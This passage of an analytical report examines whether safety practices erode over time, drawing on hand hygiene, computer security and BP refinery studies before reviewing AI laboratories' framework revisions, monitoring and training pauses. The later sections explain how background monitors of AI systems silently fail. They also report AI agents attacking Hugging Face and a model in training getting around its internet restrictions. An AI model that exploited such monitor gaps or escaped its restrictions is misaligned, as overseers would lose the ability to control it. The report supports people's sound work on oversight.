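| Staff make an effort each time | A programmer tests an agent's code before adding it to a program they maintain. Likely to last. | A reviewer reads flagged chatbot answers to protect users. Likely to decline through small skips, especially in busy weeks. |
| The measure runs by itself | Software rejects AI-written code that would crash the programmer's own program. Likely to last, because programmers complain when it breaks. | A classifier scans conversations for people planning attacks. Likely to run unchanged until someone switches it off or it breaks unnoticed. |

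Suppose the chatbot company's reviewers spend two minutes on each of 400 flagged answers, or about 13 hours a week. Four of the answers are harmful, and each would have caused a user ten hours of trouble. The check is worth doing because 13 hours of work saves users 40. But the reviewers experience only the 13 hours. If each harmful answer would have caused 100 hours of trouble, the check would save users ten times as much time but feel the same to the reviewers. Their managers may not correct this, since people get little credit for preventing harm.

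People can also benefit from a measure without feeling its effect. An automatic backup protects a programmer's files, but the programmer may not discover that it has stopped working until they need it. The backup is therefore likely to fail in the same way as the classifier, even though it protects the programmer rather than a stranger.

### Cleaning hands before and after touching a patient

Hand hygiene allows a fairly close comparison because the same person does the same brief task for different people's benefit. When healthcare workers clean their hands before touching a patient, they protect the patient, and when they clean them afterwards, they protect themselves and the next patient.

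*Systematic review of studies on compliance with hand hygiene guidelines* (Erasmus, Daha and colleagues, 2010) covers 96 studies from industrialised countries. In the 35 that measured adherence both before and after patient contact, the median was 21% before and 47% after. All five studies that compared dirty tasks with clean ones found higher adherence for the dirty tasks. Erasmus and colleagues suggest that researchers have paid too little attention to workers' own benefit as a reason for cleaning their hands. They also warn that the studies' methods were generally not very robust.

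Newer studies of individual hospitals mostly found the same gap, but its size varied greatly.

| Setting | Before touching a patient | After touching a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian hospital | 21% | 41% |
| Kenyan hospitals, before a programme | 2% | 55% |
| Kenyan hospitals, after it began | 4% | 64% |
| Indonesian hospital, before a programme | 21% | 21% |
| Indonesian hospital, after it | 17% | 34% |
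| Large specialist hospital, before a programme | 50% | 75% |
| Large specialist hospital, after it | 69% | 87% |

The Nigerian figures come from *Assessment of hand hygiene facilities and staff compliance*, which concludes that staff were more concerned with protecting themselves than with protecting their patients. *Evaluation of a program to improve hand hygiene in Kenyan hospitals* covers three hospitals that began producing and promoting alcohol hand rub. Even then, staff cleaned their hands before touching a patient on only about one in 25 occasions.

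At the Indonesian hospital described in *Intervening with healthcare workers' hand hygiene compliance, knowledge, and perception*, adherence was at first similar before and after contact. The programme then raised it after contact but not before. Staff may have responded mainly to the part that protected them. But adherence before sterile tasks, which protects the patient, also rose, from 8% to 25%. Observers recorded few such occasions.

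The last two rows of the table come from *Hand hygiene compliance among healthcare workers*. Adherence rose more before patient contact (18.5 percentage points) than after it (11.8), but it also had more room to rise before contact. The share of occasions staff missed fell by 37% before contact and by 47% after it. Even before the programme, staff cleaned their hands before 80% of sterile procedures, slightly more often than after touching a patient. They may take more care to protect patients when the danger is obvious.

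*Healthcare workers' knowledge, attitude and practices on infection prevention and control* reports the opposite pattern at two health centres in Guinea. Adherence before patient contact rose from 59% to 95%, but adherence after exposure to body fluids, when staff themselves are at risk, stayed at 0%.

### Does the patient's protection decline faster?

A practice can stay at 20% adherence for years without eroding, so a low rate before contact is not evidence of a faster decline. *Effectiveness over time of a multimodal intervention to improve compliance* comes closer to testing whether adherence before contact declines faster. It follows an intensive care unit in Rome through six three-month periods. Adherence was lower before contact than after it, both at the start and after the hospital's programme. Both rates rose and then stayed significantly above their starting levels, although one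 may have slipped more than the other.

In the Kenyan hospitals, the only practice that declined was one that protects staff. Adherence after exposure to body fluids fell from 93% to 74%, but the 93% is uncertain because observers saw few such occasions at the start.

Researchers also have to decide whether to measure "faster" decline in percentage points or relative to the starting level. Suppose adherence falls from 20% to 10% before contact and from 50% to 35% after it. The fall after contact is larger in percentage points (15 against 10), but the fall before contact is larger relative to its starting level (50% against 30%).

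Some programmes that mainly protect patients have lasted, including the Keystone project and the surgical checklist at Moinhos de Vento. Both had people tracking the results, and this tracking may matter more than whether the benefit goes to staff or patients.

### Other explanations for the gap

In nine of the 13 studies of workload that Erasmus and colleagues reviewed, staff cleaned their hands less when they were busier. Workload can't easily explain a gap in hand cleaning between the start and end of the same visit, since the nurse has the same number of patients both times. But the start may be more urgent because someone is waiting for help.

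Habit may explain more. After a dirty task, staff can often see or feel something on their hands, which may prompt them to wash without thinking about infection. They have no similar prompt when they approach a patient, and a nurse who washed on leaving the last bed may assume her hands are still clean. If the missing prompt is the main problem, an organisation could add a reminder, which is much easier than changing who suffers from a mistake.

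Some of the gap could also come from what observers can see. An auditor in a corridor can see staff use a dispenser as they leave a room, but may miss someone who cleans their hands at the bedside. Adherence before contact would then look lower than it was.

Self-protection probably explains only part of the gap, since the gap was larger for doctors than for nurses. In the few studies that separated them, nurses' median adherence was 46% before contact and 53% after it, while doctors' was 13% and 43%. These medians come from different sets of studies, but they suggest that training and the kind of work people do also matter.

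Gloves give staff some protection, so staff who clean their hands to protect themselves might do so less when wearing gloves. Cusini, Nydegger and colleagues (2013), in *Improved hand hygiene compliance after eliminating mandatory glove use*, report that hand hygiene improved at a Swiss hospital after it stopped requiring staff to wear gloves with patients who carried drug-resistant bacteria. This is consistent with the self-protection explanation, but bare hands are also easier to clean, the hospital trained staff in hand hygiene, and the two sets of observations were three years apart. In most of the glove studies that Erasmus and colleagues reviewed, staff who wore gloves cleaned their hands more often.

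The evidence that adherence depends on effort is more consistent than the evidence that it depends on benefit to the patient. Adherence to hand hygiene rose in all eight studies of hospitals that introduced alcohol rub, which is quicker to use than a sink, although some of the hospitals also ran promotional campaigns. Staff did not reliably clean their hands more often for patients at greater risk of infection. Of ten studies, four found higher adherence for these patients, five lower adherence and one no difference.

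### Signs about patients and signs about staff

If staff clean their hands mainly to protect themselves, reminding them of their own risk should help. *It's Not All About Me* (Grant and Hofmann, 2011) tested this at a US hospital. One sign read "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases", and another replaced "you" with "patients". A third, written by hospital managers, read "Gel in, wash out".

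Grant and Hofmann randomly assigned the signs to 66 soap and gel dispensers. A hospital team that did not know the hypothesis measured use by weighing the contents, for two weeks before and two weeks after the signs went up. At dispensers with the patient sign, use rose from 37% to 54% of the contents. It barely changed at those with the personal sign (35% to 34%) or the managers' sign (38% to 40%).

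The weights could not show who had used the soap, so nine months later Grant and Hofmann ran a second experiment in eight other units. Observers with nursing training secretly recorded whether staff cleaned their hands before and after touching patients. Adherence rose from 81% to 89% in the four units with the patient sign and stayed at 80% in the four with the personal sign.

The second experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. The rise with the patient sign was statistically significant and the change with the personal sign was not, but that doesn't establish a difference between the signs. Based on the paper's counts, the patient sign did about 9 points better than the personal one, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Doctors' adherence rose with both signs, from 72% to 93% with the patient sign and from 73% to 88% with the personal one, although observers recorded fewer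 than 30 occasions in each group. The first experiment is more convincing because a direct comparison of all three signs was statistically significant.

Grant and Hofmann suggest that health workers overestimate their own immunity. Staff can remember many occasions when they skipped washing and stayed well, and when they do fall ill, they can't tell whether unwashed hands were the cause. If so, they hardly notice the protection they get from cleaning their hands after contact. Comparing hand cleaning before and after contact would then show how workers respond to a measure that benefits them, but not how they respond when they feel the benefit.

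These results are compatible if staff wash after contact because their hands feel dirty. A sign about their own health would then add little, while a sign about patients might remind them of someone they had stopped thinking about. But Grant and Hofmann combined washing before and after contact, so their results don't show whether the patient sign worked best when washing benefits only the patient. They also stopped measuring two weeks after the signs went up, and acknowledged that the effect might fade as staff got used to them.

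### Why people skip security rules

Computer security rules also require regular effort from many people to prevent harm that few of them will experience. Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that ordinary users are often right to ignore them. He considers a rule worth following only if the effort it takes is less than Δ*p* × *H*, where Δ*p* is the reduction in a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim and *H* is the harm to a victim.

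Herley applies this to phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. He estimates that phishing catches 0.37% of users a year, and supposes that each victim loses ten hours recovering. Averaged over all users, that is about 2.2 minutes each per year. Someone who spent a minute a day checking web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, or 164 times the average loss, even if the checking stopped phishing completely.

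Victims' losses don't change Herley's conclusion much, because banks usually repay them. US rules limit a customer's loss from most unauthorised transfers to $50 if the customer reports the transfer within two days of discovering it. The customer therefore does the checking while the bank gets most of the financial benefit. Users also learn from experience that warnings rarely matter. Herley looked for evidence that a browser's warning about a website's security certificate had ever saved a user from harm, and found none.

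If Herley's estimates are right, people who ignore this advice are rejecting a bad rule. But the result depends heavily on the harm involved. For the chatbot company's flagged answers, the same calculation favoured checking, because users would have lost 40 hours to four harmful answers a week. Herley also wrote about consumers who give up their own time, whereas an employer pays its reviewers for theirs. He admits that data on attacks are scarce, and an average over all users gives little guidance on harms that are very rare and very large.

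In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) examine how rules affect paid employees. They argue that an organisation should manage its employees' willingness to follow security rules as carefully as it manages money. They say people comply up to a certain point, after which compliance declines. Herley cites their finding that employees widely bypassed rules on handling data, such as a requirement to encrypt laptops and portable drives. *Comply or die is dead* analyses interviews about why 126 employees broke security rules and identifies a perceived conflict between security and productive work.

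A limit on total effort would make some erosion hard to interpret. Suppose the chatbot company introduces a long form for reporting software faults, and reviewers then start to skip flagged answers. Someone who tracked only the answers might conclude that the reviewers no longer cared about users, when the new form had used up their time and patience for such tasks. A manager also can't predict which rules people will drop first just from knowing that a limit exists. They may drop the ones that protect others, or just the ones that take longest.

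### Injury rates at BP's refineries

On 23 March 2005, an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP set up and paid for an outside review of its five US refineries, led by former US Secretary of State James Baker. The report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing accidents such as falls, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, which are rare but can kill many people.

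BP had emphasised personal safety, and its injury rates had improved significantly. Before the accident, it also used those rates as its main measure of process safety, which gave it false confidence that it was controlling the risk of a major accident. Better handrails or footwear can lower injury rates by preventing falls, but they don't make an explosion less likely. The Baker Panel noted that other companies made the same mistake.

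BP collected some figures relevant to process safety, but apparently did not understand or accept what they meant. Reports to senior managers also combined figures from different sites, so by the time they reached the head of the refining business, they no longer showed how each refinery was doing. The panel found signs of complacency about serious risks at all five refineries. It warned that during a long period without an accident, "people can forget to be afraid" and safety systems can deteriorate.

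Refinery workers had at least as much to gain from preventing explosions as from preventing falls. They would have known colleagues who had fallen, but many had probably never seen a major explosion. Like the programmer with a backup, they benefited from process safety without feeling its effect. An AI company would make the same kind of mistake as BP if it treated a drop in complaints about rude or inaccurate answers as evidence that its chatbot won't help someone plan an attack.

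The Baker Panel's findings don't show that process safety declined faster than personal safety. The panel assessed the refineries in 2006 and did not measure how well staff had followed each kind of rule over the years. Managers had also emphasised personal safety more, which could explain its better results regardless of what workers noticed. The panel's mandate excluded investigating the causes of the Texas City accident, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board attributed to organisational and safety deficiencies at all levels of BP.

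### How background safeguards fail

Staff have little reason to resist a safeguard they don't notice, so neglect is a greater danger than skipped steps or hurried approvals. Someone may switch a monitor off, it may stop working properly, or nobody may read its reports. At BP's refineries, for example, the Baker Panel found that the company's management system did not ensure timely compliance with its own standards for critical alarms, emergency shutdown devices and equipment inspections. BP's audits repeatedly found overdue equipment inspections and tests.

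A background safeguard usually has drawbacks for somebody, even if most staff never notice it. A classifier that scans a chatbot's conversations uses computing power, may slow down replies and sometimes blocks harmless requests. The engineers who pay for the computing and the product managers who receive the complaints have reasons to want it removed. They can remove it for everyone with one decision, whereas a check carried out by hundreds of reviewers would lapse only if they each became careless. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking in its test cars this way.

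A monitor can also fail without anyone deciding to remove it. Suppose an engineer changes the format of the chatbot's logs and the monitor can no longer read them. The monitor then flags no dangerous conversations, just as it would if there were none. Or suppose the company adds a voice service that handles a third of all conversations, and nobody connects it to the monitor. Coverage drops from 100% to 67%, although the monitor works as well as before on the other conversations.

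Such a fault can last longer when the danger is rare. If a working monitor raises an average of four alerts a week at random times, the chance of a week with none is e⁻⁴, or about 2%, so a week without alerts would be a good reason to check that it was still running. If it raises an average of one alert a year, staff would need four years without an alert to have equally strong grounds for suspicion, and by then the company might have replaced both the chatbot and the team that installed the monitor.

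Even a monitor that works perfectly may need someone to read its alerts. Uber's supervisors rarely reviewed videos of test-car operators, a task that took time and mainly protected other people. Practices with both of these features are the most likely to decline gradually. An organisation that replaces human checks with an automated monitor may therefore only move the problem to the people who receive the alerts. A classifier that blocks dangerous actions by itself, like the one Anthropic introduced for Claude Code, relies less on people reading alerts, but someone still has to make sure that it works.

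None of these hospital, security and refinery studies tracked both a directly felt measure and a background safeguard over time. Such a study would need to score adherence to both in the same way, and a yearly average could be misleading. A monitor that fails for two weeks of the year and a reviewer who skips one flagged answer in 25 would both score about 96%. But an attacker who discovers that the monitor is down can get past it every time during those two weeks, while the reviewer would usually catch them.

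## Have AI laboratories' safety commitments weakened as releases became routine?

Hospitals can count how often staff clean their hands, but AI laboratories publish little data on how often they follow their own safety practices. Outsiders mostly have to judge the laboratories by their written promises, their release decisions and accounts from people who have worked there. OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened important promises in 2025 and 2026. But after incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI made its daily practice stricter, despite its looser written policy, by monitoring its models more widely and pausing training.

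### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. It published a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but withheld the training data and the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce spam cheaply. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

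OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, whereas a staged deployment usually releases a system to successive groups of people. A version with 355 million parameters came out in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how people might misuse the model and how software could detect text it generated. OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, and that readers found text from the full model only slightly more credible than text from the 774-million version. It concluded that releasing the model in stages had been useful.

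Months without known misuse of the smaller versions were weak evidence about the full one. But two Brown University graduates had already published their own copy of the full-size model in August, so by November withholding the original protected people less. OpenAI had also said from the start that it would revisit the decision, and it gathered evidence about the risk before doing so. The final release was therefore not a case of erosion.

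### How laboratories stage releases now

OpenAI now releases models in stages that differ mainly in who can use the model and what it can access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. Researchers first train and test a model in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that limit what it can do and have no live internet access. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally the company releases it to customers. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage.

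The last stage can have several steps. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026. It planned to extend access over the following weeks to everyone it had approved for advanced security work. It opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to all of those approved customers on 5 November.

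Fewer checks after release are poor evidence that safety practices have weakened, because the model, its users and its safeguards all change at the same time. Suppose staff read one in ten of a model's actions during research and one in 10,000 after its public release. By then, the model has passed further tests, its users are mostly doing ordinary work, and software may be reading the rest. OpenAI says that it relies more on isolation and monitoring during research and that, after release, it relies more on the model's trained behaviour and on controls built into the product.

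To find erosion, researchers would need to compare checks on the same model, with similar users and safeguards, soon after release and a year later. But developers often replace a model within a year. The reason for loosening a restriction can also be unclear. OpenAI may have widened access to GPT-5.6 Cyber because it had learned that the model was safe for more users, or because the model seemed less dangerous once a stronger one existed, and the timing fits both explanations.

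### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

Written policies are easier to compare over time. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI published a trial version, the "Beta", in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model with "High" ability in any of these needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development.

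OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, arguing that the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm and that other policies could handle it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that this made it voluntary to test whether a model could spread disinformation. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research subjects. It also decided that a model adapted from one below the High level would ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there was reason to suspect a significant gain in ability.

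Other changes strengthened OpenAI's commitments. The company made AI self-improvement a category of its own and introduced Safeguards Reports, in which staff must set out how a dangerous model could cause severe harm, how well each protection works and how much risk remains.

The most disputed addition lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area where another developer has released a system with High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer.

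Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival's equally capable model stops only 50%. People who fail with OpenAI's model can now turn to the rival's, so OpenAI's strictness prevents less harm than before. This is a reasonable argument for some adjustment, but OpenAI could cut its rate to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. The main check would be OpenAI's own judgement of whether overall risk had increased. If every developer had a clause allowing this, the weakest safeguards in the industry could lead other developers to weaken theirs.

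OpenAI gave four reasons for the new version: stronger models would need more planning, more frequent releases required tests that could keep pace, more laboratories were building advanced models, and it had learned from experience. Under this version, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, and adds "deep dives", such as work by outside experts, when its safety advisers ask for them. If a developer goes from four releases a year to twenty but still does four deep dives, the amount of expert testing stays the same, while the share of models that receive it falls from 100% to 20%.

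*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how firmly version 2 of the framework binds OpenAI. The researchers rated each provision by whether it allows, encourages, requests or demands an action, and counted a provision as a demand only if nobody could work around it. They found that the framework requests some safety measures and demands none. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the internal Safety Advisory Group and can reject its recommendations or decide without it. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

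Almost any voluntary policy would fail that test, because the company that wrote it can ignore it. Coggins and colleagues also studied only version 2, so their analysis can't show that it is weaker than the Beta. For example, they object that version 2 encourages the release of models with "Medium" ability to enable severe harm, but OpenAI had already released such a model, o1, under the Beta in 2024. Their analysis is more useful for showing how much depends on the chief executive. If that person lost interest in safety, the framework would do little to maintain the company's practices.

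### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In the Responsible Scaling Policy it first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to temporarily stop training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the safety procedures they required, according to the text quoted by PC Gamer. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains that pledge. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the most significant update so far.

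Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent. Other statements were more direct about competition. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, and Semafor reports that an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

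The argument for dropping the promise to pause is that if a careful developer stops and the others continue, less careful companies will build equally dangerous systems. Anthropic had also reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But competition was easy to foresee in 2023. A promise to pause is easy to keep until a company is tempted to break it. The temptation is greatest when rivals are close behind, so dropping the promise then removes it when it would have mattered most. Competitors' progress was also no reason to think that Anthropic's own models had become less dangerous.

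Anthropic openly announced that it was weakening this commitment, which is different from staff quietly neglecting a rule still in force. Other changes were harder for readers to discover. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked whether each company's own explanation mentioned the changes. Of the 86 significant changes in version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, the company's explanation fully identified 28, indicated another 31 only in general terms, and omitted 27. The omissions included the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

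### Do most revisions weaken the commitments?

Across 12 revisions by seven developers, Zhu found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Where the developers published an explanation, they left 70% of the weakenings unidentified or only partly identified, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

Zhu uses this difference to test Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy. The division of work within a company could account for its explanation missing many changes, but not for it missing more of the unflattering ones. Zhu thinks a better fit is the theory that organisations present a good image to outsiders and keep it separate from what they do. He does not claim that anyone hid changes deliberately. The staff who write the explanations may simply be most enthusiastic about the new measures.

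The 75% excludes the 173 new commitments Zhu counted. If all of those were counted as strengthenings, weakenings would make up about 48% of all changes, but they would still outnumber strengthenings and additions combined in OpenAI's version 2 and Anthropic's version 3.0. Counting every addition as a strengthening is too generous, because a new promise to publish a report may not make up for a lost promise to stop training. Neither percentage weights commitments by importance.

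Zhu was also the only human who coded the changes. The other coders were versions of Claude, which Anthropic makes. They agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker, and less well on whether a company had fully announced the change. Independent human coders would need to repeat the work before anyone relied on the exact percentages.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that xAI and Google DeepMind had made some commitments less specific or weaker without clear justification. It also notes that a company might simplify its public document while strengthening its internal process, so weaker wording doesn't necessarily mean weaker practice. For example, Zhu reports that Google DeepMind once defined a dangerous acceleration of AI research using the example of double the 2020 to 2024 pace, but later wrote only "from historical rates". Its staff may still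 use a precise number internally, but outsiders can no longer tell when a model has crossed the threshold.

### Learning or drift?

Barkett and colleagues propose a test for telling learning from drift, based on the timing and wording of revisions. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, and its thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If it is drifting, revisions should follow competitive events, procedures should become more permissive, and clauses about competitors should become more firmly established.

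The table applies this test to four cases. The counts are Zhu's, and "weakened" includes commitments that a company removed or moved elsewhere.

| Revision | Direction | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 weakened, 2 strengthened, 10 added | More rivals and more frequent releases, and over a year of experience |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 weakened, 4 strengthened, 26 added | Stronger competition and little regulation, and over two years of experience |
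| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, 2026 | 6 weakened, 10 strengthened, 11 added | A California law on published frameworks took effect in January |
| OpenAI, revision announced in August 2026 | Stricter practice, with the new text still to come | An attack by its own AI agents and signs of Critical ability in a new model |

The first two revisions look more like drift. Both companies cited competition, and OpenAI added a clause about rivals. It is also hard to see the looser parts of OpenAI's revision as a response to lower risk, because the company wrote in April 2025 that its models had not yet been capable enough to pose severe risks but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would be. The planned revision of August 2026 looks more like learning. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that this revision followed the company's findings about its own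 models.

Four cases can show very little. Suppose we count the first two revisions as loosened after competitive pressure and the other two as tightened after something else. If the two kinds of event had been assigned to the four revisions at random, they would still have matched the directions perfectly one time in six. The two loosened revisions also followed a period of practical experience, as the learning explanation predicts. We know about the competitive pressure and the practical experience mainly because the companies chose to mention them.

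Dates alone would not show whether competition prompted the revisions either, because competitors release models so often. If rivals release important models at random times, once a month on average, the chance of at least one release in the two months before any given date is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. Most revisions would therefore come soon after a release even if competition had nothing to do with them. The test would work better if researchers decided in advance which events count, then checked whether those events precede revisions more often than they precede randomly chosen dates.

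A competitor's release can also give developers reason to tighten their safeguards. If a rival publishes a model that helps people build weapons, the world becomes more dangerous, and every developer has reason to review its own protections. Competition doesn't always loosen safeguards, either. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI. He is quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) as saying that rivals become much more interested in a responsible practice once a few job candidates tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. But according to the post, Anthropic also encourages its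 rivals to race towards more powerful AI.

### Safety teams and the people who left

A company can keep its written policy unchanged while giving safety less money, time and authority. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

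Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned a month earlier, saying he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. William Saunders, another former employee, testified to the US Senate that September. Barkett and colleagues say that several departing researchers described standards eroding as successive releases caused no visible harm, and that agreement between independent accounts would support the drift explanation. But all three of these people had worked at the same company in the same period. Their accounts are important evidence about OpenAI in those years, but they are not independent of one another, and they are not evidence about other laboratories.

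A more recent dispute shows how hard it is to judge a reorganisation from outside. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff within existing teams had taken over responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

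The new arrangement could put expertise closer to the people who build the models. It could also leave nobody with time to consider how a model's abilities combine, such as when its hacking skill helps it get around the controls on its biological knowledge. Staff numbers, budgets and the number of releases that safety staff delayed would be better evidence of attention to safety than the name of a team. OpenAI would have to publish these figures for the periods before and after the change.

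### Testing times and late system cards

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new OpenAI models, compared with several months for earlier ones. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its new framework shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Part of the company's answer is the framework's use of automated tests, which take less time than expert ones.

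The number of days spent testing a model is a rough measure of effort. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight that would once have taken people weeks, and a model that differs little from its predecessor may need less new testing. But people often need time to discover how to get the most out of a new model. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better methods. If it halves the testing time, it has less reason to think that the bound is close to the model's true ability. Outsiders would need to know the hours, staff and level of access that went into testing each model to tell whether shorter testing was more efficient or less thorough.

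Late publication is easier to measure. Developers report safety test results in a document called a system card or model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. The next day, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised that the company would continue publishing its findings with each frontier model release. OpenAI decides which models count as frontier, so it could keep that promise while publishing cards for a shrinking share of its releases.

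When a model is released without a card, outsiders can't check the developer's safety tests while the first users are already exposed to any danger, though the developer may still have run them. Two cases from one spring are too few to establish a trend. A list of every major release since GPT-2, with the date of its card and the time allowed for outside testing, would show whether the delays had grown. The list would need to separate minor updates from new models, because more minor updates would lower the share of releases with cards even if developers treated major releases as before.

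### Published reports and outside reviews

Some safety practices have become stronger. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed the danger that the company's models might act on harmful aims of their own. It judged the risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. An internal team and METR reviewed the report, with access to unpublished evidence. Both agreed with the overall level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The exercise also led Anthropic to change how it trains its models.

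This report was practice for a future obligation. It mainly concerned Claude Opus 4, which was released in May 2025, but it came out that October, too late to have informed the release decision. By August 2026, Anthropic was publishing such reports under its new policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the company's reviews before internal deployment. It also lists changes to the company's policy since the previous report, which makes later revisions easier to follow. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarises METR's response as questioning the method while agreeing that the risk is low.

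The new policy also includes a public list of safety goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It reported meeting the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This is evidence of continued effort, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result. A goal that a company can revise is also a much weaker constraint than a promise to stop.

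Some of the old policy's triggers remained. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November, shortly before its planned stock market listing.

### OpenAI's monitoring and training pauses in 2026

OpenAI made larger changes after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run or every use of a model with access to tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for all evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. If the monitor raises its most serious alert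 and staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, so for every $100 million spent running those models, OpenAI would spend about another $20 million monitoring them. This spending is a real increase in organisational attention that outsiders could track, but someone at the company will eventually want to cut it.

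In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It paused again in September after a model in training got around restrictions on its internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the second pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

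The Insider also describes a central system that can stop a model's work within 35 seconds. If the system breaks down, it blocks all requests to the most advanced research models until it works again. A failure would therefore be obvious, unlike a failure in many background safeguards.

These pauses are evidence that competition does not always override safety. OpenAI delayed valuable work while its rivals continued, and it held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for the same reason. But both pauses came after something had gone wrong, like the renewed effort that follows an incident in a hospital, so they show less about how the company behaves in a year without incidents.

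The August changes also tested one of OpenAI's written promises. In 2025, the company said it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it announced a revision only after finding that a new model, Astra, might already have reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Four weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to set down its new practices.

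The 2025 framework also required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused many of its Astra workloads and let those that met its new security rules continue. It is hard to say whether this satisfied the requirement, because the framework never defined safeguards for the Critical level.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements for four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. At around the same time, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents of lost control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations.

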